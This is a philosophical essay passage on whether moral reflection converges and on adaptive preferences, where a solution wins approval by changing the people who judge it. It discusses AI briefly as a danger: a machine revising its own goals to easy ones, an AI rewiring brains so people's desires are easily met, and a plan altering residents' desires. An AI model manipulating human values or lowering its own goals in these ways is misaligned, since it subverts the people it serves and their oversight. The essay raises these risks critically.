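
People might not become much more altruistic as they get richer, even once they have everything else they want. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of those earnings. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this is only weak evidence about the distant future.

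Now suppose antirealism is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, on which what is good depends on each person's preferences or idealised preferences. Reflection would then involve too many free choices for people to reach the same view. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. They would also have made choices along the way, such as how much to favour simple theories over strong intuitions. If twenty such questions remain and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty.

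Assuming independence is unrealistic, because people who agree about one moral question are more likely to agree about the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask whether people would converge closely enough to create a nearly perfect future, which they think is a very narrow target. Choosing a water system or a pension reform requires much less agreement. Even without convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse see some hope for the future, partly because people with different values can trade.

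Michael Smith is more optimistic. In 1994 he argued that moral debate has tended to bring people to agree on issues such as slavery and women's rights, and that it would probably continue to do so among fully rational people. He thought the best explanation was that they were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". Michael Huemer has made a similar argument about the spread of liberal values, writing that slavery ended because it was unjust. On this view, moral agreement has the same kind of cause as agreement among physicists, who tend to agree in the end because there are facts about physics to find.

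Even if people have converged, something other than good arguments may have caused it. Hassan lists several such causes in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Good speakers can persuade people with bad arguments. In one study, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. In a 1936 experiment, people watching a spot of light in a dark room at first gave very different accounts of how it moved, but their accounts grew closer when they had to give them in front of the group. Powerful societies have also imposed their values on weaker ones, which had few means of arguing back.

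MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if China had industrialised first, today's values might be less individualistic, and people might be citing convergence on those values as evidence of moral truth.

Smith's argument would be stronger if societies with little contact had reached the same non-obvious conclusions by reasoning, especially conclusions that went against their interests. The abolition of slavery partly fits, because some people who profited from slavery came to oppose it. But other countries abolished it because Britain forced them to, and a historian would have to separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of force.

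Superintelligent advisers could make this kind of evidence harder to find. If everyone consulted the same few systems, people's values might converge only because of the systems' training.

### When the solution changes the judge

A solution can also win approval by changing the people who judge it. Jon Elster, in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, used the term adaptive preference formation for the way people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a government cuts pensions and the elderly stop hoping for holidays, a survey may find them as satisfied as before, but it would be strange to conclude that the cut did them no harm.

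Petersen calls the habit of changing one's desires to suit the facts "thinkful wishing". It is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which people change their beliefs to suit their desires. A machine that can revise its own goals would have a reason to do the same, because it would score better on goals that are easy to reach.

A machine could also change what we want. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI with the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground, since this could satisfy more desires than building a world that people want now. It would also end every conflict between the doctor and the farmer. They quote David Chalmers's warning against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

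Most solutions change people less dramatically and without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI proposes that a town give up paid work and spend most of its time in shared virtual worlds, while human planners propose better jobs and a livelier high street. The residents might rate the plans out of 10 like this:

| Who is judging | AI's plan | Human plan |
|---|---|---|
| Residents today | 4 | 7 |
| Residents after ten years of the AI's plan | 9 | 3 |
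| Residents after ten years of the human plan | 2 | 8 |

Today's residents prefer the human plan, but whichever plan the town adopts, the residents will later be glad that it did. They would rate the AI's plan 9 out of 10 after living with it, and the human plan 8. But if those later ratings were the test, a pill that made everyone rate their lives 10 out of 10 would beat both plans.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people face choices like this in ordinary life. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know beforehand what it will be like, and having a child may change what they care about most. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but they are now judging as vampires. Paul suggests that people in this position can decide only whether they want to discover what the new life is like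 and who they would become in it, since they can't sensibly choose by imagining how they will feel.

It makes some sense to let the earlier self decide, because nobody else can make the choice, and the later self doesn't exist yet and may never. But a rule that people should never adopt values they would now reject would have stopped many good changes. A boy who hates reading would never have to learn, and a slave owner could refuse to listen to arguments that might make him an abolitionist.

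The later self has experience that the earlier self lacked. A parent, for example, knows something about parenthood that the childless person didn't. But later selves approve of bad changes as well as good ones, and brainwashing works because its victims come to approve of it. So the later self's approval is weak evidence that a change was good unless we also know how the change came about.

One sign of trouble is that the same method could have produced any belief. If a speaker could have convinced the crowd of the opposite just as easily, the crowd's opinion is weak evidence for what he said. This can't be the whole test, since people would probably have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and nothing seems wrong with loving the one they did grow up in. Elster's distinction between adapting and learning also helps. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone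 lowers the branch, his earlier indifference reflected only what he could reach. A person who has learned to like opera usually still likes it when other entertainment becomes available.

The metaethical theories disagree about whose judgment, if anyone's, settles whether the plan is good. A relativist can say that each self is right by its own standard, so the town can only judge by the standard it has now. A full-information theorist would ask an idealised resident, but Sobel's objection applies because that judge would have to know what both lives are like. A realist would say that both selves could be wrong, since neither today's 4 nor tomorrow's 9 determines whether the plan is good.

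The town could still let volunteers try the virtual worlds for a year, then live outside them for another year before giving their verdict. They wouldn't be perfect judges, because people who volunteer probably expect to like it. But they would have experienced both ways of life, and their neighbours could still disagree with them. If the AI's plan began by altering everyone's desires at once, nobody would be left to compare the two.
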